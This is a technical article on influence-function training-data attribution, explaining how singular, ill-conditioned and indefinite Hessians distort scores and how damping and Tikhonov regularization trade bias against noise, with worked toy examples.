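# Trusting training-data attribution when the Hessian is indefinite and ill-conditioned

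## How influence functions score training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples, or groups of them, affect a machine-learning model's behaviour. Practitioners use it to find mislabelled data, debug models and trace outputs to their sources, sometimes to help answer copyright questions. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models, which takes one training run per example. An influence function replaces the retraining with a first-order estimate. That estimate needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. In deep networks this matrix usually has no usable inverse, and the various workarounds give different scores.

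Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how estimates react to unusual or contaminated data. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) trace them to Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation and Jaeckel's 1972 "infinitesimal jackknife", and credit Cook and Weisberg (1982) with the closed formula still in use. The early problems were tiny. One of Cook and Weisberg's, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to deep learning by computing scores without forming the full Hessian.

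### A model with one parameter

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to make the average loss over the N training examples small. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every example, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on an example with value x. For four examples with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average loss is a parabola with its minimum at their mean, θ = 3. Its second derivative, or curvature, is 1 everywhere. At θ = 3, the slopes of the four individual losses are 2, 1, 0 and −3, which sum to zero.

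Deleting the 6 upsets that balance, so the lowest point moves left. The influence estimate of the move is the deleted example's slope divided by N times the curvature, which is −3/(4 × 1) = −0.75. The true move is −1, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because the deleted example also supplied a quarter of the curvature, and a first-order estimate doesn't account for that loss. In this model the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true move, so with a thousand examples the error is 0.1%.

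Dividing by the curvature matters far more, because when the curvature is small, a slight change to the loss moves its minimum a long way. With the same slope of −3 and a curvature of 0.01, the estimated move would be −75.

### The general derivation

In a network θ is a vector with thousands to billions of entries. The slope becomes the gradient ∇, a vector with one slope per parameter, and the second derivatives fill the Hessian H. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z, R(θ) the average loss over all N examples, and θ̂ the trained parameters. The derivation starts by giving z a little extra weight ε:

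θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 returns the original model, and setting ε = −1/N removes z, because z has weight 1/N in the average. The first assumption is that the minimum is unique, since otherwise θ̂(ε) is not a well-defined function of ε.

The second assumption is that training has reached that minimum, where the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

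This stationarity condition holds for every ε near zero, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well:

[∇²R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂(ε))] dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the bracket reduces to H. Writing g for the training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) leaves H dθ̂/dε = −g. Solving this for the parameter change takes the third assumption, an invertible Hessian:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹g

Removing z therefore moves the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹g, which is the one-parameter formula with a matrix in place of the curvature.

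What people usually want to know about is the model's behaviour on some query, such as its loss on a test example or the margin by which it prefers the correct class. Call that measurement f and its gradient at the trained parameters q. By the chain rule,

change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

The product qᵀH⁻¹g is the influence score. When f is a loss, a positive score means that removing z would increase the query loss, so z was helpful. Sign conventions vary between papers. Koh and Liang's score describes the effect of adding weight to z and has a minus sign, which many later formulas drop.

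A strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, has a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian, so the only remaining assumption is that training reaches the minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses these assumptions to derive the formula from the implicit function theorem, and gives logistic regression with an L2 penalty as an example. Deep networks don't meet the assumptions, because they have many minima and engineers often stop training before reaching any of them. If the gradient isn't zero when training stops, Koh and Liang's version of the derivation, which expands the stationarity condition as a Taylor series, has an extra term, −H⁻¹∇R(θ̂). This term is the same whichever example is removed, and represents the effect of further training.

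However, the formula can also be derived without assuming a convex loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) obtains influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the optimizer's successive steps. So the scores are not meaningless just because deep networks violate the textbook assumptions, but the violation does leave open what they estimate.

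Computing the inverse Hessian is a separate obstacle. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang instead compute the inverse Hessian-vector product H⁻¹q with iterative solvers that use the Hessian only to multiply vectors. Each query needs only one such solve, after which scoring each training example takes a gradient and a dot product.

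### The score as a sum over eigenvectors

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix merely stretches: Hv = σv. The eigenvalue σ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular, unit-length eigenvectors v₁, …, vₚ, and its inverse has the same eigenvectors with each σₖ replaced by 1/σₖ. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use this spectral form to compare approximations of the inverse. Substituting it into the score gives

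qᵀH⁻¹g = Σₖ (vₖᵀq)(vₖᵀg) / σₖ

Each term applies the one-parameter calculation along one eigenvector, multiplying the query gradient's component by the training gradient's component and dividing by the curvature.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 2 along the first eigenvector and 0.01 along the second, and q and g each have components 1 and 0.1 along these eigenvectors. The first direction contributes 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 to the score, and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 1. The second, flat direction therefore supplies two thirds of the score, even though it accounts for only about one percent of each gradient's squared length.

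The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. Along a direction in which those examples vary little, the parameters can move far without raising the loss on them much, so z has an outsized effect there. To test what H⁻¹ contributes, they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for a test image of a 7 without it. Every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and any two images overlap. With H⁻¹ included, many of the harmful images were 7s. Omitting the inverse is therefore not a safe way to avoid the problems it causes.

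### What retraining can confirm

The most direct way to check a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing z, training again, and recording the change in f. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a neural network, the change to be predicted is ambiguous because retraining can start from the trained parameters or from a new random initialization, and Bae, Ng and colleagues point out that the two may not reach the same minimum. The derivation of influence functions is local, so it corresponds more closely to retraining from the trained parameters.

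Retraining from scratch also introduces randomness, because the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore give different models. Averaging the leave-one-out change over many seeds can reduce this noise, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that it often obscures the effect of a single example.

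Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built on this the measure that most of the field now uses, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half the data).
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the measurement f over the seeds.
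3. Predict f for each subset by adding up the contributions of the examples in it. For an influence function, an example's contribution is qᵀH⁻¹g with the sign reversed, since the score describes removal and the sum runs over examples that stay in.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes, that is, the correlation of their ranks.

A method's LDS is this correlation averaged over many queries. A first-order expansion in the example weights is linear, so adding contributions is as valid as the first-order estimate itself.

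Four subsets are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a training set has examples a, b, c and d, which contribute 3, 1, −1 and −2 to the margin on some query, and models retrained on these subsets produce the margins in the table.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Margin after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| a, c | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| b, d | −1 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
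| c, d | −3 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |

Two ranks are off by one, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × (1 + 1)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Multiplying all four contributions by a hundred would not change the result, because LDS depends only on order. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the size of an effect. Ranking random half-size subsets well also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for one particular example. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that LDS drops sharply when each subset leaves out a single example.

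LDS also tests only the sum of the scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares it with the direct predictions of nonlinear datamodels, which predict a network's output from the list of data it trained on. One datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with retraining, but its LDS was 0.386 when the experimenters first reduced it to one additive score per group of training data. The two numbers are the same for influence functions, which are already additive.

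### Averaging over seeds

Even a perfect attribution method would have an LDS below 1 if the retrained outputs were noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the shortfall in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let ν be the variance of f across seeds divided by its variance across subsets. When r seeds are averaged per subset, the remaining noise shrinks the Pearson correlation by a factor of √(1 + ν/r), and the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way.

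Their median estimate of ν was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a text-classification task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image collection. When ν is 3.43, the measured correlation is less than half of the true correlation with one seed per subset, about 77 percent of it with five seeds, and about 92 percent with twenty. Park and colleagues averaged five seeds, while Bae, Lin and colleagues averaged twenty on CIFAR-10. Two published scores for the same method can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the method, and a fairly good predictor may get only a modest LDS on a noisy task.

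More seeds require more training. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 for a single experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. Vary and colleagues show that estimating the seed noise from as few as two runs per subset, and correcting for it, reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

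The scores are also noisy, because they depend on the gradients and curvature of one trained model. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of models with different seeds, compute qᵀH⁻¹g for each from its own gradients and curvature matrix, and average the results. Ensembling usually raises LDS, partly because LDS compares predictions with outcomes that are themselves averages over seeds. The averaged score describes an example's effect on a typical run of the training procedure, so it may be wrong for the weights of one deployed model. It can also miss an effect entirely, because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues show, some training examples greatly change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily moving the mean.

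## Singular, ill-conditioned and indefinite Hessians

An influence score divides by the curvature along each eigenvector of H, so it becomes unreliable when some eigenvalues are zero, close to zero or negative. The Hessians of trained networks tend to have all three kinds. Papers often describe all three as making the Hessian non-invertible, although only an eigenvalue of exactly zero does. Each kind distorts the score differently, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

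Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. Finding the parameter shift δ that follows the removal of an example means solving Hδ = g/N. A singular Hessian violates uniqueness and sometimes existence, while an ill-conditioned one violates stability. An indefinite Hessian can meet all three conditions and still give a meaningless answer. For instance, if its eigenvalues are 10 and −10, the equation has a single, stable solution, but that solution is not a minimum of the loss.

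### Singular: the response is not unique

The loss is flat to second order along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue zero. If δ solves the equation, so does δ plus any multiple of v. If g has a component along v, the equation has no solution.

Even a network with two weights can have a singular Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) uses one that multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by w₂. Suppose the input is 1, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, so the minima form a curve. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, in which one weight grows as the other shrinks.

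This ambiguity is harmless because the network's output for a positive input depends only on the product w₁w₂, so the query gradient q has no component along the curve. Problems arise when a query depends on something the training data do not determine. For example, if one pixel is black in every training image, the training gradient for the weights applied to that pixel is always zero. A query image in which the pixel is lit has a nonzero gradient for those weights, and the corresponding term of the score is 0/0.

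Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that influence functions still work when the loss has several minima, as long as each is a strict local minimum. The score at a minimum then predicts how that minimum moves. Networks often fail this condition because their minima are connected, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls the classical score "theoretically ill-defined" for them. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a covariance over parameters near the trained model instead of the inverse Hessian.

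### Ill-conditioned: the response magnifies errors

Suppose a Hessian has four eigenvectors, with curvatures 10, 0.1, 0.001 and −0.01. The table gives the gradient products (vₖᵀq)(vₖᵀg) for one query and three training examples, A, B and C. Each example's exact score is the sum of its products after dividing each by the corresponding curvature. The last column shows how much an error of 0.001 in a single product would change the score.

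| Curvature σ | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Shift from an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.1 |
| **Exact score** | **1.5** | **3.3** | **−0.2** | |

The same error in the product changes the score ten thousand times more along the direction with curvature 0.001 than along the one with curvature 10. Example B has the highest score, but 3 of its 3.3 points come from the flatter direction, where the product is 0.003. If that product were 0.001, B would score 1.3 and A would rank first. B's lead is fragile, but this doesn't show in the scores because they all come from solving the equation exactly.

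The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, ignoring signs. In the toy example it is 10/0.001 = 10,000. The lecture notes *Discrete Inverse Problems and Regularization* show that the relative error of the solution can be as large as the condition number times the relative error of the data. An error of 0.01% in g could therefore become an error of 100% in δ. This is the worst case, and errors along sharply curved directions change δ much less.

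### Indefinite: there is no minimum to follow

Example C has a different problem. Its only nonzero product lies along the eigenvector with curvature −0.01, where the loss bends downward. Let t be the distance moved along this eigenvector v. If training had stopped where the overall gradient is zero, removing C would change the loss along v by

−(vᵀg/N) t + ½σt²

Solving Hδ = g/N finds the point where the slope of this expression is zero, t = vᵀg/(Nσ). This point is a minimum when σ is positive and a maximum when σ is negative. The maximum lies on the opposite side of the starting point from the direction gradient descent would take. C's score of −0.2 implies that removing C lowers f, but a short stretch of further training would raise it.

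How far the parameters would move is also unknown, because the quadratic decreases without bound in both directions and only higher-order terms can stop the descent. The quadratic therefore doesn't define a new minimum after removal. Increasing the damping λ can restore a minimum. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) requires λ to exceed the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

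Wei and colleagues also account for the final parameters often not being stationary. They compare further training without z to further training on the full data, which cancels the movement common to both and leaves a correction specific to z. This correction changes g in the influence formula to g + ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ, where Δ is the shift that further training on all the data would cause. Standard scores omit the correction, which is reasonable only if Δ is small.

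### Where negative curvature comes from

The Hessian is a sum of two matrices, and only one of them can make it indefinite. Let uᵢ be the network's outputs on training example i, and Jᵢ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. Write Mᵢ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and eᵢₖ for its first derivative with respect to output k. Applying the chain rule twice gives

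H = G + R, where G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀMᵢJᵢ and R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²uᵢₖ

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, and the residual R contains the effects of their nonlinearity. For any direction v, vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jᵢv)ᵀMᵢ(Jᵢv). If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, none of these terms is negative, so any negative curvature must come from R. R can also add positive curvature, as Hong and colleagues note, so discarding it can remove positive curvature as well as negative.

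Suppose, for example, that training of the two-weight network stops early at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, where the output is 0.25 and e = −0.75. All four entries of G are 0.25, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. R is zero on the diagonal and −0.75 off it, so H has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. Replacing H with G would remove the negative curvature but introduce a zero eigenvalue.

Hong and colleagues list three cases in which R vanishes, at least in part:

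- **Near-perfect fit.** If the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, all the eᵢₖ are close to zero. In the two-weight network this happens at w₁ = w₂ = 1.
- **Very wide networks.** With suitable initialization and a small learning rate, the outputs stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training, so ∇²uᵢₖ is close to zero.
- **Within the layers of a ReLU network.** The output w₁w₂ is linear in each weight separately, so R affects only the entries that link one layer to another. The blocks of H for single layers equal those of G, but the full matrices can differ.

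How much R matters depends on how long the model has trained. Hong and colleagues trained small eight-layer networks on 8-by-8 images of digits, then replaced H with increasingly crude approximations, starting with G. They used tanh activations so that R would not vanish within layers. After 10 epochs (passes through the data), the step from H to G accounted for 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, the shares were 0.04% and 5%. Dropping R thus looks safe for these networks once they fit the data well, but harmful before that.

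In networks with one hidden layer, trained for 100 epochs, the step's share of the error rose from 1.3% at 32 units to 9.2% at 128, although the theory of wide networks predicts that R shrinks as width grows. This doesn't refute the theory, because the share can rise when other errors shrink, and 128 units is far from the theoretical limit. But it suggests that moderate width is a poor reason to ignore R.

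A local quadratic built on G can also describe a language model's training well near the end of the run. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text. At ten checkpoints they replaced the loss with a quadratic whose curvature matrix was G, continued training on the quadratic, and compared the result with the real run. Starting from the halfway point, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the token budget. Starting from the 90% checkpoint, it did so for 8.4 to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest stretch they tested. They tested predictions of the overall loss, not of the effect of single examples.

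Replacing H with G fixes only the indefiniteness. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend G for models that haven't converged, but they still add damping because G can have zero eigenvalues. It often must have them, because each training example raises the rank of G by at most the number of network outputs. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so G has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues and more than 95% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero.

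### Spectra of trained networks

Sagun and colleagues computed every eigenvalue of H exactly in 2016 and 2017, which is feasible only for small networks. For larger image classifiers, Ghorbani and colleagues and Papyan used the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies H by a vector and condenses the results into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the distribution of those of H. As Meterez and colleagues recount, this early work found a bulk of eigenvalues and a few large outliers, about as many as there were classes.

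Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, plotted the Hessian eigenvalues of a convolutional network with 20,728 parameters, trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST. Many eigenvalues were zero and the rest decayed quickly. The Hessian's rank (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) fell during training, so the matrix became more singular as the model converged. When they tried to make the network forget 80% of its training images, one update skipped the zero eigenvalues but inverted all the others. Because some of those were close to zero, the update had an average length of about 3,700, and it reduced test accuracy from 88% to 9%, roughly the level of guessing.

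Lee and colleagues expect rank to change in jumps because singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with connected minima, predicts abrupt transitions during training. In a small linear network that learned to classify living things, the example "dog" helped the model learn "sparrow" while the model was separating animals from plants. The "dog" example became harmful once the model began to separate mammals from birds, and leave-one-out retraining showed the same reversal. Scores for the same pair of examples can therefore have opposite signs at different checkpoints.

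In a language model, the eigenvalue spectrum is smoother near zero. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a head of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. Below the head, the eigenvalues of G followed a power law with no visible break. The k-th largest was roughly proportional to k^−0.96, so an eigenvalue a hundred times further down the list was about 80 times smaller. The exponent for H was about 0.65. Neither spectrum changed much between the middle and the end of training.

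Because the eigenvalues show no break, it is hard to say how many directions the data determine. *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, a textbook on numerical inversion, warns that rank is not a useful concept when eigenvalues decay gradually to zero, because it depends on the chosen threshold. For such networks, the difference between a singular Hessian and an ill-conditioned one is a matter of degree.

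H also had negative eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues then studied H rescaled by the step sizes of Adam, the optimizer they used. The negative eigenvalues of the rescaled H were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. Almost all of this extreme negative curvature was in one type of layer, and they suspect that rarely active neurons cause it. Influence functions normally use the unscaled H, so these magnitudes don't directly apply to them.

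There is little evidence about the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did the same for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. Both were limited to about ten Lanczos steps, which can reveal outliers but give little information about the eigenvalues near zero. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues, but they measured curvature on Wikipedia text because OpenAI has not released the training data, and they call the plot "only indicative". A model can be at a minimum of its own training loss and still have negative curvature on other text.

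### Do gradients satisfy the Picard condition?

A small eigenvalue does no harm if the gradient's component along its eigenvector is even smaller. The standard test is the discrete Picard condition, which requires the data's components along the eigenvectors to decay faster than the eigenvalues. *Discrete Inverse Problems and Regularization* credits this condition to Hansen (1990). *The regularization theory of the Krylov iterative solvers LSQR and CGLS* (2017) gives a precise version, in which each component is proportional to the corresponding singular value raised to a power greater than 1.

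The same test applies to the products in the toy example. Between the first two directions, the curvature falls by a factor of 100. A's product falls by a factor of 200 and is zero after that, so A passes. B's product falls by a factor of only 50, then by a factor of less than 7 while the curvature falls by another factor of 100, so B fails.

In image deblurring, there is good reason to expect the condition to hold. A blurred photograph is the product of a known blurring matrix and the true image, so its components are those of the true image multiplied by the matrix's singular values, which play the role of eigenvalues. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) explains that the photograph's components decay as required unless fine detail dominates the image.

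A training gradient has no such history, and a short calculation suggests that it usually fails. For the common likelihood losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ over the training inputs with labels sampled from the model's predictions. The mean square of vₖᵀg is then σₖ, so a typical component has size √σₖ. Dividing by σₖ gives 1/√σₖ, which grows as the curvature shrinks.

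Flat directions inflate the score less than the parameter shift, because the score also contains the query gradient. If the query resembles the training data, vₖᵀq is also about √σₖ in size, so each term of the score is of order 1 whatever the curvature. Millions of flat directions can therefore together outweigh the few sharp ones. Real labels and near-perfect fits will change these sizes, and an unusual query can have much larger components along flat directions.

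Meterez and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−a) and the squared gradient component, divided by that eigenvalue, falls as k^(−b). The component itself then falls as k^(−(a+b)/2), so the Picard condition requires b > a. For G, they estimated a ≈ 0.96 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, so the condition clearly fails. For H, they estimated a ≈ 0.65 and b between 0.3 and 0.6, so it fails more narrowly. These values of b describe the gradient of the whole training loss, rescaled for Adam, not the gradients of single examples. For single examples, the Fisher calculation gives b = 0, which is even further from satisfying the condition.

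### Where the analogy with inverse problems is loose

Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, define an inverse problem as recovering an unknown x from measurements y that are approximately F(x), where F is known. In a CT scan, x is the density of the tissue, y is the X-ray readings and F is the physics that connects them. In influence functions, the vector g corresponds to y, but it is exact up to rounding because it is the derivative of the loss on one example. The matrix corresponds to F and is uncertain, since researchers usually estimate it from a sample of the data and often in low precision.

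Sampling error can make the inverse Hessian unstable even when the distribution of eigenvalues is stable, because the inverse also depends on the eigenvectors and on tiny absolute differences near zero. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times more data barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but this does not show that the inverse is stable. In the toy example, an error of 0.002 that turned the eigenvalue 0.001 into −0.001 would change B's score from 3.3 to −2.7. The same error in the eigenvalue 10 would have no visible effect. Numerical precision matters for the same reason. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of their Hessian-vector products at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16.

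Errors also come from the first-order approximation and the random seed. An engineer can often measure a scanner's noise and choose the regularization strength to match, but the combined error of an influence score has no comparable noise level. The same algebra still applies, because dividing by a small σ magnifies any error, and regularization limits the magnification by replacing 1/σ with something smaller.

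## Damping and the bias it introduces

Damping replaces H with H + λI before the inversion, where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive number. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by λ, so the influence score becomes

qᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g = Σₖ (vₖᵀq)(vₖᵀg) / (σₖ + λ)

If no eigenvalue is negative, damping makes every denominator at least λ, so an error in a gradient product is multiplied by at most 1/λ. But damping also introduces an error into every term, which can be small or large, even when the gradients and the curvature are exact.

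### The filter factor

Dividing a damped term by the exact one gives the filter factor, the fraction of the exact inverse that damping keeps along an eigenvector:

φ = σ/(σ + λ)

φ is an S-shaped curve when plotted against σ on a logarithmic axis. It is 0.99 at σ = 100λ, 0.91 at 10λ, 0.5 at λ, 0.09 at λ/10 and 0.01 at λ/100.

φ changes gradually, falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as the curvature falls by a factor of 81. A network's spectrum has no gap that spans this range. Under the power law that Meterez and colleagues measured for G, about a hundred directions have φ between 0.1 and 0.9 for every one that damping leaves nearly intact (φ above 0.9).

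When λ far exceeds every eigenvalue, the curvature has almost no effect on the score, which approaches qᵀg/λ and so ranks examples by the dot product of gradients. Wei and colleagues get the same expression by leaving the Hessian out of their quadratic model of further training. In their experiments, these first-order scores sometimes matched a short stretch of further training well, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions matched further training more consistently, though never as well as the first-order scores at their best.

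The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss and the weights are scaled. Wei and colleagues sum the loss over the N examples instead of averaging it, which makes H N times larger, so λ must also be N times larger to have the same effect. Rescaling the weights can change the effect of λ even when the network's function stays the same. In the earlier two-weight network, with input 1 and training targets that average 1, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) define the same function. For an example with target 0, the exact score for its effect on the output is 1 at both pairs of weights. But the curvature is 2 at the first pair and 4.25 at the second, so damping with λ = 1 gives scores of 0.67 and 0.81, respectively.

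### Bias and amplified noise

Let c be the exact gradient product along one eigenvector and e an error in it. The damped term is φ(c + e)/σ, and it differs from the exact value c/σ by

−(1 − φ) c/σ + φ e/σ

The first part is the regularization bias and the second is the amplified noise. *Regularization by Spectral Filtering* (O'Leary, 2005) derives the same split for image deblurring. Raising λ increases the bias from zero towards c/σ and shrinks the noise from e/σ towards zero. If the errors are random, damping multiplies their variance along each eigenvector by φ².

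Example B from the toy Hessian shows the tradeoff. Along its flattest direction, the curvature is 0.001 and the product is 0.003, so this direction contributes 0.003 / 0.001 = 3 to the exact score. The table assumes an error of 0.001 in the product.

| λ | Bias | Amplified noise | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | −0.27 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 0.001 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
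| 0.02 | −2.86 | 0.05 | 2.90 |

Here damping increases the worst-case error, because the sum of the two magnitudes in the formula rises with λ when c is larger than e. When c is smaller than e, the sum falls. If the product had been 0.0003, for example, damping with λ = 0.02 would have cut the worst-case error from 1 to 0.33. Damping therefore helps along directions where the product is mostly error and hurts where it is mostly signal.

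O'Leary explains that in deblurring, a filter removes mainly noise because the image satisfies the discrete Picard condition. Training gradients probably don't satisfy it, so damping an influence score may discard a good deal of real signal.

Damping is easier to justify as protection against errors in the curvature matrix. The 0.002 error in the smallest positive eigenvalue moved B's exact score by 6 points, but it moves the damped score by only 0.015 when λ = 0.02.

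### Two methods called Tikhonov regularization

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, call H + λI "Tikhonov damping", and Zhu and Cangelosi also use Tikhonov's name for the added λI. In inverse-problems theory, adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix itself is Lavrentiev regularization. Hofmann and Plato (2017), in *On ill-posedness concepts, stable solvability and saturation*, set the two methods side by side. For a symmetric H, they are:

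- Lavrentiev: δ = (H + λI)⁻¹g/N
- Tikhonov: δ = (H² + μI)⁻¹Hg/N

When H + λI has only positive eigenvalues, Lavrentiev's δ minimizes the quadratic model of the loss after removal plus a penalty ½λ‖δ‖² on the distance moved. Tikhonov's δ instead minimizes ‖Hδ − g/N‖² + μ‖δ‖², which favors short steps that nearly satisfy the stationarity equation Hδ = g/N. Maxima and saddle points of the quadratic model satisfy this equation too, not only minima.

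The Tikhonov filter factor is σ²/(σ² + μ), which equals one half when |σ| = √μ, so a μ of 0.0001 is comparable to a λ of 0.01. Squaring removes the sign of σ, so the denominator cannot vanish and the factor always lies between 0 and 1.

Lavrentiev's method adds σ to each eigenvalue of the Hessian. Its theory requires an accretive operator, which for a symmetric matrix means one with no negative eigenvalues, so an indefinite Hessian violates this condition. If an eigenvalue λ is negative, the denominator λ + σ can be zero, and the score has a pole at λ = −σ.

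Along a direction with exactly zero curvature, Lavrentiev's method multiplies the gradient component by 1/λ, while Tikhonov's multiplies it by zero. An error of 0.001 in the product of the training and test gradients' components along that direction adds 0.05 to a Lavrentiev score at λ = 0.02 and 10 at λ = 0.0001, but nothing to a Tikhonov score.

Calling damping "Tikhonov regularization" is partly justified when the damped matrix is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Because G is an average of terms JᵢᵀMᵢJᵢ, it equals KᵀK, where K stacks the blocks Mᵢ^½Jᵢ/√N. K describes how the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of G. Applying Tikhonov's method to K means inverting KᵀK + λI, which is G + λI. The term is therefore accurate for Zhu and Cangelosi, who damp G, if the network is linearized. This justification does not extend to Ma and Nyarko,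 who add λI to H precisely because H can have negative curvature.

### The toy scores under each method

The next table shows recomputed scores for the three training examples. For the last row, we divide by the absolute value of each eigenvalue, which is another way to remove negative curvature.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 1.50 | 3.30 | −0.20 |
| Damping, λ = 0.001 | 1.49 | 1.80 | −0.22 |
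| Damping, λ = 0.005 | 1.48 | 0.79 | −0.40 |
| Damping, λ = 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.55 | infinite |
| Damping, λ = 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Tikhonov, μ = 0.0001 | 1.50 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Absolute eigenvalues | 1.50 | 3.30 | 0.20 |

A's score barely changes, because nearly all of it comes from curvatures of 0.1 and above. B's score falls sharply, and A overtakes it at a λ of about 0.0015. Which example ranks higher for this query therefore depends on λ, a setting unrelated to either example.

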